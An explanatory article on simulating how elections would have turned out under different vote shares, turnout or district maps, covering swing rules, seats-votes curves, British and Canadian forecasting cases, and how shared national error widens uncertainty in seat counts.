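# Simulating how an election would have turned out with different votes or voters, and how far to trust the answer

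## Votes, seats and the "what if" question

A counterfactual election simulation calculates how many seats each party would have won if something about an election had been different. The analyst starts from real results, changes one or more stated features (the parties' vote shares, the people who turned out, or the way voters fall into districts), holds the rest fixed, and counts the seats again. Political scientists use these simulations to study electoral systems, journalists use them to explain results, and lawyers use them in court to argue that a party drew a map in its own favor.

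Most of the interest in simulating elections comes from systems with single-member districts, where each district has one seat that normally goes to the candidate with the most votes. Voters elect the United States House of Representatives, the British House of Commons and the lower house of India's parliament this way. Votes in one district don't count in another. A candidate who wins by one vote gets the same single seat as one who wins by fifty thousand, and votes for the losers elect nobody.

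A party's seat total depends on how many supporters it has and where they live. For example, a country might have two parties, A and B, and three districts of 100 voters each. Party A has 165 of the 300 votes, or 55%.

| Where A's 165 voters live | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Seats for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 55 | 55 | 55 | 3 |
| Mostly in two districts | 60 | 60 | 45 | 2 |
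| Crowded into one district | 75 | 45 | 45 | 1 |

In the bottom row, party B wins two of the three seats with 45% of the vote, even though no voter has changed their mind.

*Agent-based Simulation of District-based Elections* (Mitra, 2022), which focuses mainly on India, explains why seats can fail to match votes in real countries. People tend to settle near others of the same religion, language, caste or income, and parties often draw on such groups. A small party whose supporters live close together can win a few strongholds, while a much more popular party with thin support everywhere may win hardly any seats. The people who draw district lines can make this mismatch better or worse, though geography limits them. *Gerrymandering Metrics* (Duchin, 2018) gives the example of a state where every household contains three Republicans and two Democrats. Every possible district there is 60% Republican,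 so Republicans win every seat under every map.

### Description, forecast and counterfactual

The US House elections of November 2026 prompted three kinds of question. Some people wanted a description of what happened, such as that Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 seats. Others had wanted a forecast of what would happen. Before polling day the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan publication that rates races, had rated nine of the districts that Republicans had redrawn in their own favor somewhere between "toss up" and "likely" Democratic. *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Republicans had lost all nine by shortly after two the next morning, so those ratings could be checked within a night.

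Cameron also quotes Kosuke Imai, a professor of government and statistics at Harvard, who predicted before the election that Republican results "would be worse if there were no mid-decade redistricting". This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had differed, rather than an ordinary forecast. The official count records only how Republicans did under the new maps, not how they would have done under the old ones.

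*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, the last of which means predicting features of the world "if the world had been different". In medicine, confusing these tasks can hurt patients. An algorithm may predict very well which heart patients will die within five years, and a past hospital stay may be one of its best predictors, but this doesn't show that admitting fewer patients would save lives. Similarly, a forecaster might find that incumbents who spend heavily tend to lose, because worried incumbents spend more, without knowing what would happen if they spent less.

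King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, count forecasts as a type of counterfactual because the outcome does not exist yet. But they grant that it "will eventually become known", which is the most important difference here between a forecast and a simulation of an election with different votes or voters.

*JudgeIt II*, by Gelman, King and Thomas, presents one program for evaluating an election that has taken place, a new map before anyone has voted under it, and an election under conditions that never held, such as term limits that stopped incumbents from running again. The output has the same form each time, so it doesn't help distinguish these questions, even though the true answer will become known for only some of them.

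### Why nobody can check the answer directly

The standard statement of the difficulty comes from the statistician Paul Holland. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, considers some unit *u*, which could be a person, a classroom or a country, and two conditions it might meet, *t* and *c*. Write Y<sub>t</sub>(u) for the outcome under the first condition and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) for the outcome under the second. The effect of having *t* rather than *c* is then

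Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u).

For the House in 2026, let *t* be the maps that states used, *c* the maps of 2024, and Y the number of Republican seats. Officials counted Y<sub>t</sub>, but nobody can ever count Y<sub>c</sub> because the country held the election once, under one set of maps. Holland calls this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". No one can observe both outcomes on the same unit, and therefore the effect can't be observed either.

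Holland describes two ways around this problem. One is to take many units, expose some to *t* and others to *c*, and compare the averages, as in a drug trial. This is hard to do with national elections because each happens only once, and courts and legislatures won't assign maps at random. The other is to assume that something stays the same. If you flick a light switch on and then off, you feel sure you know what the lamp does in both positions because you assume the room did not change in between. You would be less sure if the lamp had been flickering by itself. Election simulators mostly take the second approach, assuming, for instance, that someone who voted Republican in a redrawn district would also have voted Republican in the old one. Evidence can make such an assumption more or less believable, but Holland argues that nobody can test it outright in a particular case.

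This makes it hard to know how accurate a simulation is. Hernán and colleagues argue that no measure computed from the data can give the accuracy of a causal estimate, even if the data are perfect. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the more general point that prediction and causal inference have different targets and tests, and that success at one does not establish success at the other.

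King and Zeng illustrate this by fitting a straight line and a curve to the same set of points, all of which lie between 1 and 2 on the horizontal axis. Within that range the two fit almost equally well, so it makes little difference which one you use. Further out they separate until they give very different answers, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them. The farther a question lies from what has been observed, the more the answer can depend on the choice of model. If a simulator has reproduced ten close elections, there is some reason to trust it on an eleventh close one, but much less reason to trust it on a landslide.

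### Three things to change

Analysts could simulate a change to any feature of an election, but most simulations involve changes to the parties' vote shares, who votes, or how voters are divided among districts.

*How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (Axios, 2026) estimates that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president in 2024, would have had to win the national vote by about 3.4 percentage points to carry a majority of House districts. She lost it to Donald Trump by 1.5 points, so she would have needed a shift of nearly five points in the margin. Missouri voters added a similar test to their state constitution in 2018. *Implementing partisan symmetry* (2020) explains that the amendment called for shifting an index of election results by each whole number of points from minus five to plus five to see how a proposed map responded.

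Other people ask about vote shares to judge fairness. If Democrats won 65% of the seats with 60% of the vote, would Republicans also have won 65% of the seats with 60% of the vote? Duchin quotes Justice Anthony Kennedy, who was wary in 2006 of striking down a map over results in "a hypothetical state of affairs", partly because the answer depends on a guess about where the people who switch parties live.

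On who votes, the survey organization Pew asked what would have happened in 2024 if every eligible American had cast a ballot. Its researchers interviewed a panel of adults in the week after the election and matched their answers to official turnout records. According to Pew Research Center's *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, 44% of the nonvoters would have supported Trump and 40% Harris. You can do the rest by hand. About 64% of eligible people voted, and they split 49.7% to 48.2% for Trump. Combine them with the 36% who stayed home:

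- Trump: 0.64 × 49.7 + 0.36 × 44 ≈ 47.6
- Harris: 0.64 × 48.2 + 0.36 × 40 ≈ 45.2

That agrees with the 48% to 45% in OPB's *Trump still would have won in 2024 even if everyone had voted* (2025). The calculation is reasonable, but it relies on what people told an interviewer days after Trump had won, and some may have shifted toward the winner. It also doesn't estimate seats, which would require knowing which districts the nonvoters live in and whom they prefer for other offices. Good Authority's *Trump also captured the support of nonvoters who stayed home* reports a separate survey in which nonvoters leaned to Trump by four points but backed Democrats for Congress at higher rates than voters did. Higher turnout might therefore have affected the Democrats differently in the presidential and House races.

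Imai was answering the question about districts, which is how Republicans would have done in 2026 without the new maps. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, compared the results with what the 2024 maps would have produced and estimated that Republicans won several more seats than they otherwise would have. Some Democrats had been saying that the Republican maps ended up helping Democrats. A researcher can also compare the results with computer-drawn maps instead of the old ones. *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* (2022) does this with simulated maps that no party designed.

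It is hard to say exactly what "without the new maps" means. Cameron describes California's new Democratic map as a direct response to the Republican plans in Texas, so an analyst who restores the old Texas map must decide whether to restore California's too. If California's old map returns, Republicans regain some of the seats they lost under the new one. If it doesn't, the simulation describes a country in which California retaliated against something that never happened. Rakich avoids this problem by using the 2024 maps everywhere. Even then, some candidates would have run in other districts, and the redistricting fight itself angered voters. An analyst who leaves all of that unchanged is estimating what the same votes would have produced under other lines, which is a narrower question than the one most readers have in mind.

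### The parts of a simulator

Simulators range from a few rows in a spreadsheet to programs with millions of artificial voters, but they all have the same four parts:

1. A **baseline**: the real or estimated district results from which the simulation starts.
2. A rule for applying the change.
3. A source of random variation, because districts never move in perfect step.
4. A rule for turning votes into seats.

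In the middle row of the little country above, party A has 60%, 60% and 45% of the vote in the three districts, or 55% overall. With that row as the baseline, we can ask how many seats A would have won with 47% overall. The simplest rule for applying the change is uniform swing, which takes eight points from A in every district and leaves it on 52%, 52% and 37%. (Proportional swing would instead multiply A's share by the same factor everywhere.) The votes-to-seats rule gives each district to the party with more votes, so A still wins two of the three seats with a minority of the vote.

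That answer is less certain than it looks. If each district's share varies at random around its new value, independently of the others, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a miss) of four points, A wins each of the first two districts about 69% of the time and the third almost never. Over many thousands of runs, A takes two seats in about 48% of them, one seat in about 43%, and none in just under 10%. Two seats is still the most likely result, but the chance of a different result is slightly more than half.

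The four parts do not deserve equal trust. Hernán and colleagues point out that a program can work out what would have followed from a different move in Go, because the rules of the game are fixed and fully known. The votes-to-seats rule is also fixed and known, so if the votes are right, the seats will be right. The baseline is often nearly as reliable, at least where it comes from official returns and both parties ran a candidate. The other two parts, how the votes move and how they scatter, depend on how people behave, and nobody knows the rules for that.

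### Two meanings of "calibrated"

People who build simulators often describe them as "calibrated", a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. Mitra uses it for adjusting a simulator's parameters until it reproduces known results. The program tries many settings and keeps those whose simulated elections come close to the real one. "Fitted" is a clearer word for such a simulator. In forecasting, "calibrated" usually describes probabilities that match observed frequencies, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

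A simulator can have the first property without the second. For example, a builder might give a simulator a separate setting for each district and adjust the settings until it reproduces the last election exactly. The builder then enters the true national vote at the next election and lets each district vary at random with a standard deviation of one point. In 40 districts, party A's simulated share centers on 51.6%, which gives it about a 95% chance of winning each, or about 38 expected wins. If the standard deviation in real districts is 2.5 points, A's true chance in each is about 74%, and it should win about 30.

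The perfect fit could not have revealed this problem, because one past result per district shows where to center the simulated shares but not how widely to spread them. To learn the spread, the builder has to compare the stated chances with many outcomes, which only real elections can provide.

A simulator can also produce well-calibrated probabilities while using almost no information. If two parties always split a country's districts evenly, a program that gives each party a 50% chance in every district is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help predict who will win any particular district.

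## Moving vote shares across districts

If a simulation raises a party's vote share from the 44% it won to 50%, the six extra points could be spread evenly across districts or added mostly in districts the party was already winning. Different rules for spreading them can turn the same national vote into very different parliaments.

### Three rules

Write *v* for the party's share in one district, *V* for its overall share in the baseline, and *V′* for its overall share in the counterfactual election. Uniform swing, the rule in the three-district example, is then

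v′ = v + (V′ − V)

and proportional swing is

v′ = v × (V′ / V)

A third rule works on the logistic scale, which replaces each share with the logarithm of its odds. (A share of 20% has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.) Every district then moves by the same amount *x* on that scale:

ln(v′ / (1 − v′)) = ln(v / (1 − v)) + x

There is usually no formula for *x*, so a computer tries values until the new district results add up to *V′*. Because odds can be any positive number, the new share is always between 0 and 100%.

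The differences are small when the swing is small, but become obvious when a party's support collapses, for example from 45% to 21%, roughly what British pollsters were reporting for the Conservatives in June 2024. Here *x* is the value that takes a district from 45% to 21%.

| Share before | Uniform | Proportional | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 41% | 30% | 38% |
| 45% | 21% | 21% | 21% |
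| 20% | −4% | 9% | 8% |

Uniform swing favors a declining party in its safe seats. With 41% of the vote in a contest between several parties, the party probably still wins the first of these districts, while with 30% it may well lose. The logistic rule falls in between here. It moves districts near 50% the most, so the same small change in *x* shifts a district at 50% nearly three times as far as one at 10% or 90%.

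Uniform swing's best-known fault is that it can produce negative shares, like the −4% in the example. Germany's Free Democrats lost 9.8 points nationally between 2009 and 2013, so uniform swing gives them a negative share wherever they started below 9.8%. Proportional swing can put a growing party above 100%. If you reverse the example, so that the party grows from 21% to 45%, a district that started at 50% ends up at 107%.

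Proportional swing also treats the two parties in a two-party contest differently. Suppose party A has 60% of the vote in one district and 40% in another, and loses a tenth of its share in both, falling to 54% and 36%. Party B then rises from 40% to 46% in the first district, a gain of 15%, and from 60% to 64% in the second, a gain of about 7%. Only one party's share can change by the same factor in every district, and the analyst has to choose which.

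If the analyst always scales down the vote shares of the party that is losing votes, no share can leave the range from 0 to 100%. *On measuring two-party partisan bias in unbalanced states* (2020) compares uniform swing with a proportional rule that stays in this range, using Pennsylvania and California. When the Democrats' simulated vote is large, the proportional rule gives them more seats than uniform swing does, because the most Republican districts flip at a lower Democratic vote.

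The logistic rule avoids both problems, since one party's odds are the reciprocal of the other's. *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* uses it for US House districts, adding a random national swing and a random error for each district.

### Drawing the seats-votes curve

Republicans won one of Oregon's five congressional seats in 2016. Their shares of the two-party vote were 22.1%, 38.3%, 41.7%, 44.6% and 71.9%, which average 43.72%. Uniform swing estimates what they would have won with an average of 50% by adding 6.28 points to each share.

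| Republican share in 2016 | After adding 6.28 points | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 22.1% | 28.38% | Democrat |
| 38.3% | 44.58% | Democrat |
| 41.7% | 47.98% | Democrat |
| 44.6% | 50.88% | Republican |
| 71.9% | 78.18% | Republican |

So Republicans win two of the five seats with half the vote. The same calculation works for any other statewide average. A district where Republicans won v% of the vote changes hands when the swing brings it to exactly 50%, which happens at a statewide average of 43.72 + (50 − v), or 93.72 − v. For the district at 44.6%, this is 49.12%. Repeating this for all five districts gives the whole seats-votes curve, which rises in steps.

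| Average Republican share | Republican seats |
|---|---|
| Below 21.82% | 0 |
| 21.82% to 49.12% | 1 |
| 49.12% to 52.02% | 2 |
| 52.02% to 55.42% | 3 |
| 55.42% to 71.62% | 4 |
| Above 71.62% | 5 |

Republicans could gain or lose many votes on the second step without their seat count changing. Beyond it, three districts change hands within about six points, so a small error in the assumed vote, or in how one district responds to it, can change the predicted number of seats.

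You can also use the curve to compare the parties at the same vote share. Republicans win one seat with 47% of the vote, but Democrats win two with 47%, which is their share when Republicans have 53%. Measures of partisan bias are based on differences like this one, and some lawyers and reformers use these measures to test district maps.

The "average" here is the plain average of the five districts, so each district counts equally, whatever its turnout. Katz, King and Rosenblatt (2018), in *Theoretical Foundations and Empirical Evaluations of Partisan Fairness in District-Based Democracies*, show that this average equals the party's share of all votes only if turnout is unrelated to how districts vote. They prefer the plain average for judging maps because, they argue, mapmakers can exploit unequal turnout, and weighting by turnout would hide its effect.

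Another way to get a curve is to fit a formula to the results of several real elections. Katz and colleagues describe a straight line and a more flexible form called the bilogit:

S(V) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α₀ − α₁ ln(V / (1 − V))))

Here α₀ tilts the curve toward one party, and α₁ controls how sharply seats respond to votes. With α₀ = 0 and α₁ = 1, each party's share of seats equals its share of votes. With α₀ = 0 and α₁ = 3, a party with 55% of the vote gets about 65% of the seats. This approach is weak because it has little data. American states normally redraw their maps every ten years, so an analyst gets about five elections per map, and the fitted curve depends heavily on the formula.

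Very occasionally, real elections provide both of the results someone wants to compare, so no swing rule is needed. In 2012, Democrats averaged about 52% of the district vote for Wisconsin's lower house and won 40% of the seats, so Republicans won 60% of the seats with 48% of the vote. In 2014, under the same map, Democrats averaged 48% of the vote and won 36% of the seats. Comparing what the two parties won with 48% of the vote still requires assuming that the two years were otherwise alike.

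### Which rule fits past elections

Katz and colleagues tested uniform swing on 646 elections to American state legislatures between 1968 and 2016. They included only chambers with at least 20 single-member districts, where both parties contested at least half the seats and the map had not changed since the previous election. For each election, they added the actual swing to the previous election's district results and compared the predicted share of seats with the actual share.

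The median error rounded to zero at four decimal places, and the mean was a tenth of a percentage point. Half of the errors lay between 2.5 points too high and 2.1 points too low, or about two seats either way in a 100-seat chamber. The errors seemed no worse when the swing was large. Katz and colleagues consider these figures an upper bound on the rule's true error, because candidates and campaigns also changed between elections.

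This is strong evidence for a fairly specific claim. The researchers gave the rule the correct statewide swing, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the swing. They also scored the total number of seats, which can be right even when the rule picks the wrong districts, if the mistakes cancel. A median error of zero mostly means that the rule isn't biased toward either party. Half of the predictions still missed by more than the range above.

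Proportional swing's error was three times as large on the same data, according to a finding cited in *On measuring two-party partisan bias in unbalanced states*.

The evidence from Germany is less one-sided. *How Swing Model Assumptions Shape Vote-to-Seat Predictions* (Erfort, Gschwend and colleagues, 2026) compared uniform swing, proportional swing and several variants on the last eight federal elections. The differences were generally modest, although the choice of model did affect how precise the predictions were. In a simulation study, uniform swing did better when there were more parties, when districts varied less around the national trend, and when the national swing was larger. The last result is a little surprising, because uniform swing can produce negative votes when a party's vote share falls sharply.

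Uniform swing and proportional swing may each fit only some electorates. *Multi-district preference modelling* (2017) describes artificial electorates with an adjustable setting, *p*, that makes landslides possible when it is large. Over 1,000 simulated changes of opinion, uniform swing fitted better with *p* at zero and proportional swing fitted better with *p* at 0.1. If so small a change in how opinions form can change which rule fits better, there is no reason to expect the same rule to fit better in every country and decade.

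Wilson and Grofman (2022) are harsher. They list properties that a sensible two-party swing rule should have, conclude that using either of the usual rules is a bad idea, and offer a simple alternative that has all the properties. I think the American results limit how much this matters in practice, because a rule can lack one of these properties and still estimate seat totals well.

### Britain in 2015

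Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan built a rule of their own for the British general election of 2015, which they describe in *Combining national and constituency polling for forecasting*. They had two sets of estimates to reconcile: a forecast of each party's national vote, and estimates of its current support in each of 632 constituencies (the British word for districts). Adding the same number of points to every constituency would have given some small parties negative votes. They used this instead:

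v′ = F(F⁻¹(v) + x)

*F* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The logistic rule uses the logistic curve for *F*. Hanretty and colleagues chose the generalized normal distribution, with settings that make the curve almost straight through the middle and bend it sharply at the ends. This rule behaves like uniform swing until a party nears zero. In the example of a fall from 45% to 21%, the party's share in the 65% district falls to 41%, just as under uniform swing, but its share in the 20% district falls to just under 1% instead of −4%.

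The forecast gave the Conservatives 278 seats and Labour 267, and none of its 2,000 simulations produced a Conservative majority. The Conservatives won a majority with 330 seats. The forecast was 52 seats too low for them, 35 too high for Labour, 19 too high for the Liberal Democrats, and off by four in total for the Scottish and Welsh nationalists, a combined error of 110 seats.

The swing rule seems to have had little to do with this. Hanretty and colleagues blame the national polls, which were wrong by more than the researchers had allowed for. When they put in the true national shares afterward, their typical error in a constituency was 2.62 points, against 3.84 for uniform swing applied separately in England, Scotland and Wales. That comparison somewhat overstates the new rule's advantage, because their method also started from constituency polls and local characteristics, while ordinary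 uniform swing starts from the last election's results. Some of the improvement must come from the better baseline, but the two figures don't show how much.

### The argument over Britain in 2024

By 2024 many British pollsters were using multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP). They fit a model to a very large national survey, predict how each type of person in each constituency would vote, and average the predictions, weighting each type by its share of the constituency's population. These models predicted that the Conservatives would lose the most support where they had been strongest, which is roughly proportional swing.

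Peter Kellner, a veteran pollster, objected that swings between British elections had historically been close to uniform, and so the models were wrong. In *Why is the MRP so variable* (2024), Chris Hanretty, who worked on the polling company Survation's model, accepted Kellner's premises but denied that the conclusion followed. An MRP estimate describes an election held today. Months before polling day, the parties haven't told voters who can win locally, and many voters don't know how they will vote. Hanretty argued that as voters learn, their answers come to reflect the local contest and the estimated swings become more uniform.

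Hanretty tested this with the Liberal Democrats, whose support is unusually concentrated. He fitted the same simple model to successive waves of the British Election Study, a long-running survey, to estimate how much an extra point of Liberal Democrat support at the last election added to the party's support at the time of the survey. Uniform swing implies one point. In February 2014, more than a year before an election, the estimate was a third of a point. It jumped toward one near elections, although it fell just short in 2017 and was still quite low in 2015. The model had only 40 parameters, against nearly ten thousand in Survation's, but the results show that a proportional pattern in an early survey can fade without a change in method.

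Models of individual voters lean toward proportional swing because past vote is such a strong predictor. Fisher and Dibden (2024), in *Breaking the swingometer*, point out that these models therefore amount to a table of the share of each party's old voters who stay or leave. If 47% of Conservatives stay loyal everywhere, the party keeps 47% of its old share everywhere. Uniform swing requires a party to lose a larger proportion of its voters where it was weaker. To lose 24 points in every constituency, it must lose 37% of its voters where it had 65% of the vote, and 80% where it had 30%. Tactical voting or loyalty to a sitting MP could produce this pattern, but a survey model has to detect it in the data.

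Past elections support uniform swing less than Kellner assumed. Fisher and Dibden examined British cases in which a party's vote had dropped by at least nine points, and added one from Canada.

| Party and election | Where the losses fell |
|---|---|
| Conservatives, 1906 | Worse than proportional in the strongest seats |
| Conservatives, 1929 | Broadly proportional, and worse in the safest seats |
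| Conservatives, 1945 | Somewhat proportional, with great variation |
| Labour, 1983 | Fairly uniform |
| Progressive Conservatives, Canada, 1993 | Worse than proportional in the strongest seats |
| Conservatives, 1997 | Mostly uniform, but smaller where the party started below 25% |
| Labour in Scotland, 2015 | Broadly proportional |
| Liberal Democrats, 2015 | Much lighter than proportional in the strongest seats |

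The Canadian party fell from 43% to 16% of the vote and from 169 seats to two. The Liberal Democrats show how a result can look uniform. Their vote share fell by an average of 14.9 points where their MP was standing again and 24.6 points where the MP was not. Incumbents' personal followings offset the proportional losses, and the party won as many seats as uniform swing would have given it. Proportional swing everywhere would have left it with no seats.

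Negative votes explained only part of the gap between the projections, and the rest came from beliefs about how voters behave. In *Why wait for Survation?* (2024), published on the eve of the election, Hanretty calculated that a uniform drop of 20 points would put the Conservatives below zero in almost 90 seats. But these negative votes came to only about 1% of the national total, so the party would have had to lose just one extra point elsewhere to offset them.

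| Projection or result | Labour seats | Conservative seats |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform swing, late June polls | | about 190 |
| Average of MRP models, late June | | under 100 |
| Uniform swing, average vote shares from MRP models | 370 | |
| Survation's MRP model, two days before the vote | 484 | 64 |
| Result | 411 | 121 |

Survation's last update, on polling day, had Labour on 470 seats. Its projections had already drawn criticism. Prospect's *A recent poll predicted a 468 seat Labour landslide. Is that realistic?* observed that in ten seats an earlier projection had Labour rising from third place, with less than 20% of the vote, past both the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. YouGov's model left Labour third in all ten and gave six of them to the Liberal Democrats.

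Both camps missed, partly because the polls were wrong. Survation put Labour on 42% of the vote, but it got 34.7% in Great Britain. To judge the rules themselves, we have to apply them to the actual vote shares. The Conservatives fell from 44.7% to 24.4%, while Labour rose only from 33% to 34.7%. In a seat where the Conservatives had 55% in 2019 and Labour had 30%, uniform swing predicts about 35% to 32%, and the Conservatives hold on. Proportional swing predicts about 30% to 31.5%, and Labour wins. Uniform swing gives Labour the seats where the Conservatives had led it by less than 22 points, while proportional swing gives it those where the Conservatives had less than about 1.9 times its vote.

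Uniform swing misses the result by more with the actual vote shares than with the June polls. The Conservatives did better than in those polls and Labour did worse, so the actual shares give the Conservatives more than the 190 seats that uniform swing gave them in June, and Labour fewer than 370. The Conservatives won 121 seats and Labour won 411. Assuming proportional losses moves both totals closer to the actual ones, but a national formula can't capture local tactical voting, and the exact seat count depends on how the analyst treats the smaller parties.

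*Data quality, backtest* (2026), a page on an anonymous elections website, tests two methods on 649 constituencies using May 2024 polls instead of the real vote shares. Uniform swing picked 71.2% of the winners, and a model of voters moving between parties picked 77.5%. But the second model's stated probabilities scored worse, and the polls had Labour on 44%, so the test is weak evidence for anything beyond which method picks more winners.

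After the election, Hanretty concluded that the swing against the Conservatives had been proportional, judging by how many seats Labour won on such a low share of the vote. In April he had explained the pattern differently and expected it to fade as the campaign went on. Survation's model got the general shape of the swing right, but it got the national vote wrong and overestimated Labour's total by 73 seats.

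### More than two parties

The British case also shows that these rules are awkward to apply with several parties. If the analyst multiplies each party's share by its own factor, the shares in a district no longer add up to 100%, and rescaling them changes the national totals the analyst started from. Uniform swing adds up correctly unless a share goes negative or a party doesn't stand in every district. Methods designed for two parties don't solve this, because the analyst has to either ignore the smaller parties or group the parties into two blocs and assume that nobody switches within a bloc.

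Linzer (2012), in *The Relationship between Seats and Votes in Multiparty Systems*, avoids choosing a swing rule at all. His method estimates what kinds of district a country has and then invents new elections out of similar districts. His main example is the Canadian election of 1979, in which the Liberals won 40% of the vote and 40% of the seats, while the Progressive Conservatives won 36% of the vote and 48% of the seats. It works as follows:

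1. Sort the districts by which parties stood. The three national parties stood in all 282 districts, and a fourth party, Social Credit, stood in 103 of them. This makes one group of 179 districts and another of 103.
2. Pick a reference party, here the Liberals, and replace each other party's share with the logarithm of its ratio to the Liberal share. These numbers can take any value, and shares calculated back from them always add up to 100%. Record the number of votes cast in the district as well, since small and large districts may vote differently.
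3. Describe each group with a mixture model, which treats the districts as coming from a few overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Two clusters were enough for each group. Among the districts with four parties, one cluster held those where the Liberals ran far ahead of everyone.
4. Draw imaginary districts from the clusters, 179 of one kind and 103 of the other, and convert them back into votes. Add up the national vote and count the seats.
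5. Repeat this many times. Linzer ran 50,000 imaginary elections.

The analyst then picks out the imaginary elections in which a party did one point better than it really did, and those in which it did one point worse. The average difference in seats gives what Linzer calls the swing ratio:

swing ratio = (average seat share at V + 0.01 − average seat share at V − 0.01) / 0.02

For the two largest parties the ratio was about 2, so one more point of the vote brought about two more points of the seats. The ratio was 1.8 for the New Democrats and 0.7 for Social Credit. The simulations also produce a local seats-votes curve for each party. The Progressive Conservatives needed about 37% of the vote for a majority of seats, while the Liberals needed almost 46%. This nine-point gap came from where their supporters lived.

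Linzer could check part of this against the 1980 election. In his model, the Progressive Conservatives lost an average of 0.8 points for each point the Liberals gained, and that is what happened. On average, the New Democrats also lost a little in the model as the Liberals rose, while Social Credit gained, but in 1980 the New Democrats gained and Social Credit lost. Linzer counts both results as consistent with the model because they fell within its range of plausible outcomes, but a range that includes movement in either direction gives little guidance about where votes will go.

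The method's main assumption is that votes change over time in the same way they differ between places. If the New Democrats and Progressive Conservatives tend to be strong relative to the Liberals in the same districts, the simulated elections will tend to move those two parties' votes up or down together. That may be reasonable for a small change, but it is less clearly so for a year when voters abandon one party for another in a pattern unlike that of any existing district.

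Because the districts are imaginary, Linzer's method also can't show which real seats would change hands, as even the crudest uniform swing can. Its simulated elections extend only about ten points on either side of the real vote shares, and Linzer declines to go further. Testing whether the Canadian system was biased against the New Democrats, for example, would require knowing how many seats a larger party would have won with the New Democrats' share of the vote, and he argues that a single election doesn't hold enough information to answer that.

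## Estimating the uncertainty of a simulated seat count

A swing rule on its own gives a single seat total for each national vote. The three-district example showed that even the most likely total can be wrong about half the time.

A single total can also be far from the average result. Suppose a swing rule puts party A on 51% in each of 40 districts. Counting the winners gives A all 40 seats, because it treats each narrow lead as a certain win. But if A's real share in each district varies around 51% with a standard deviation of four points, A wins each district about 60% of the time, or about 24 seats on average.

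### Building a random simulator

To get a range of results, analysts run the election many times on a computer and add random errors each time. A typical simulator builds a party's share of the vote in a district from four parts:

share = expected share + lasting local difference + national swing + local surprise

The **expected share** is what the analyst would predict from the last result, whether the sitting member is running again, and similar facts.

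The **lasting local difference** covers whatever makes a district vote differently from its expected share year after year. *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* (Ebanks, Katz and King, 2024) gives the example of Minnesota's 7th district, which favored Donald Trump by about 30 points in 2016 and 2020. Collin Peterson, a Democrat who opposed abortion and supported a border wall, held it from 1991 to 2021.

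The **national swing** is one random number that the program adds to every district in the same election. It represents the effect of events that move the whole country, such as the Republicans' "Contract with America" campaign in 1994.

The **local surprise** is a separate random number for each district that represents the effect of local events. In 2006, for example, Tom DeLay, the Republican leader in the House, resigned after an indictment, too late for his party to put a replacement on the ballot in his Texas district. He had regularly won there by 35 points or more, but a Democrat beat the Republican write-in candidate by more than eight points.

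The program adds up the four parts in every district, gives each seat to the winner, and counts the seats. It repeats this thousands of times, drawing new random numbers each time. If party A wins a majority in 3,000 of 10,000 runs, its estimated chance of a majority is 30%.

*Consistency of Forecasts for the U.S. House of Representatives* (2018) rebuilds a forecast of this type by the political scientists Bafumi, Erikson and Wlezien. Their model first predicted that Democrats would win 53.6% of the national House vote in 2018. Each simulated election then began with a national swing drawn at random from the range of error around that prediction.

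### Why the shared swing matters

Suppose party A has a 50% chance of winning each of 40 races, so it wins 20 on average. If the errors are independent across districts, the number of seats A wins behaves like the number of heads in 40 coin tosses. If the districts share all of their error, A wins either all 40 seats or none.

The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the seat count is

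40 × ¼ + 40 × 39 × c

where *c* is the covariance between A's wins in any two districts, a measure of how much they tend to happen together. With independent errors *c* is zero, which leaves a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3 seats. With fully shared errors *c* is ¼, so the variance is 400 and the standard deviation is 20 seats. For errors that follow a bell curve, *c* = arcsin(ρ) / 2π, where ρ is the correlation between the errors in two districts, and that gives the cases in between.

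| Standard deviation of national swing | Standard deviation of local surprise | Standard deviation of seats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4 points | 3.2 |
| 2 points | 4 points | 7.7 |
| 4 points | 4 points | 11.8 |
| 4 points | 0 points | 20 |

In the third row, every total from 0 to 40 is equally likely.

A's chance of winning any single district is 50% in all four rows, so an analyst who checks the districts one at a time could find nothing wrong with a simulator that badly understates the uncertainty of the seat total. With 400 even races, the standard deviation falls from 8% of the seats to 2.5% if the errors are independent, but it is still half of the seats if they are fully shared.

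The 2015 British forecast went wrong in this way because Hanretty and colleagues allowed too little for errors in the national polls, which affected every constituency at once.

A counterfactual simulation needs a random national swing only when the national vote has to be estimated. If the question is how many seats Republicans would win with exactly half the vote, the national vote is fixed and only the differences between districts are uncertain. Simulating what would have happened if everyone had voted requires an estimate of the national vote, and any error in that estimate affects all the districts at once. Including a random swing in the first simulation would make the range of seat counts too wide, and omitting it from the second would make the range too narrow.

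### The Gelman-King model

Andrew Gelman and Gary King published the usual model for American legislative elections in 1994, and their program JudgeIt made it easy to use. The version that Ebanks and colleagues treat as standard is

v<sub>it</sub> = X<sub>it</sub>β<sub>t</sub> + γ<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

Here v<sub>it</sub> is the Democratic share of the two-party vote in district *i* at election *t*. X<sub>it</sub> is a list of facts about the district: the previous vote, which party won last time, whether an incumbent is running, whether either party has no candidate, and whether the district is in the former Confederacy. β<sub>t</sub> is the weight on each fact. The lasting local difference is γ<sub>i</sub>, and ε<sub>it</sub> is the local surprise. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

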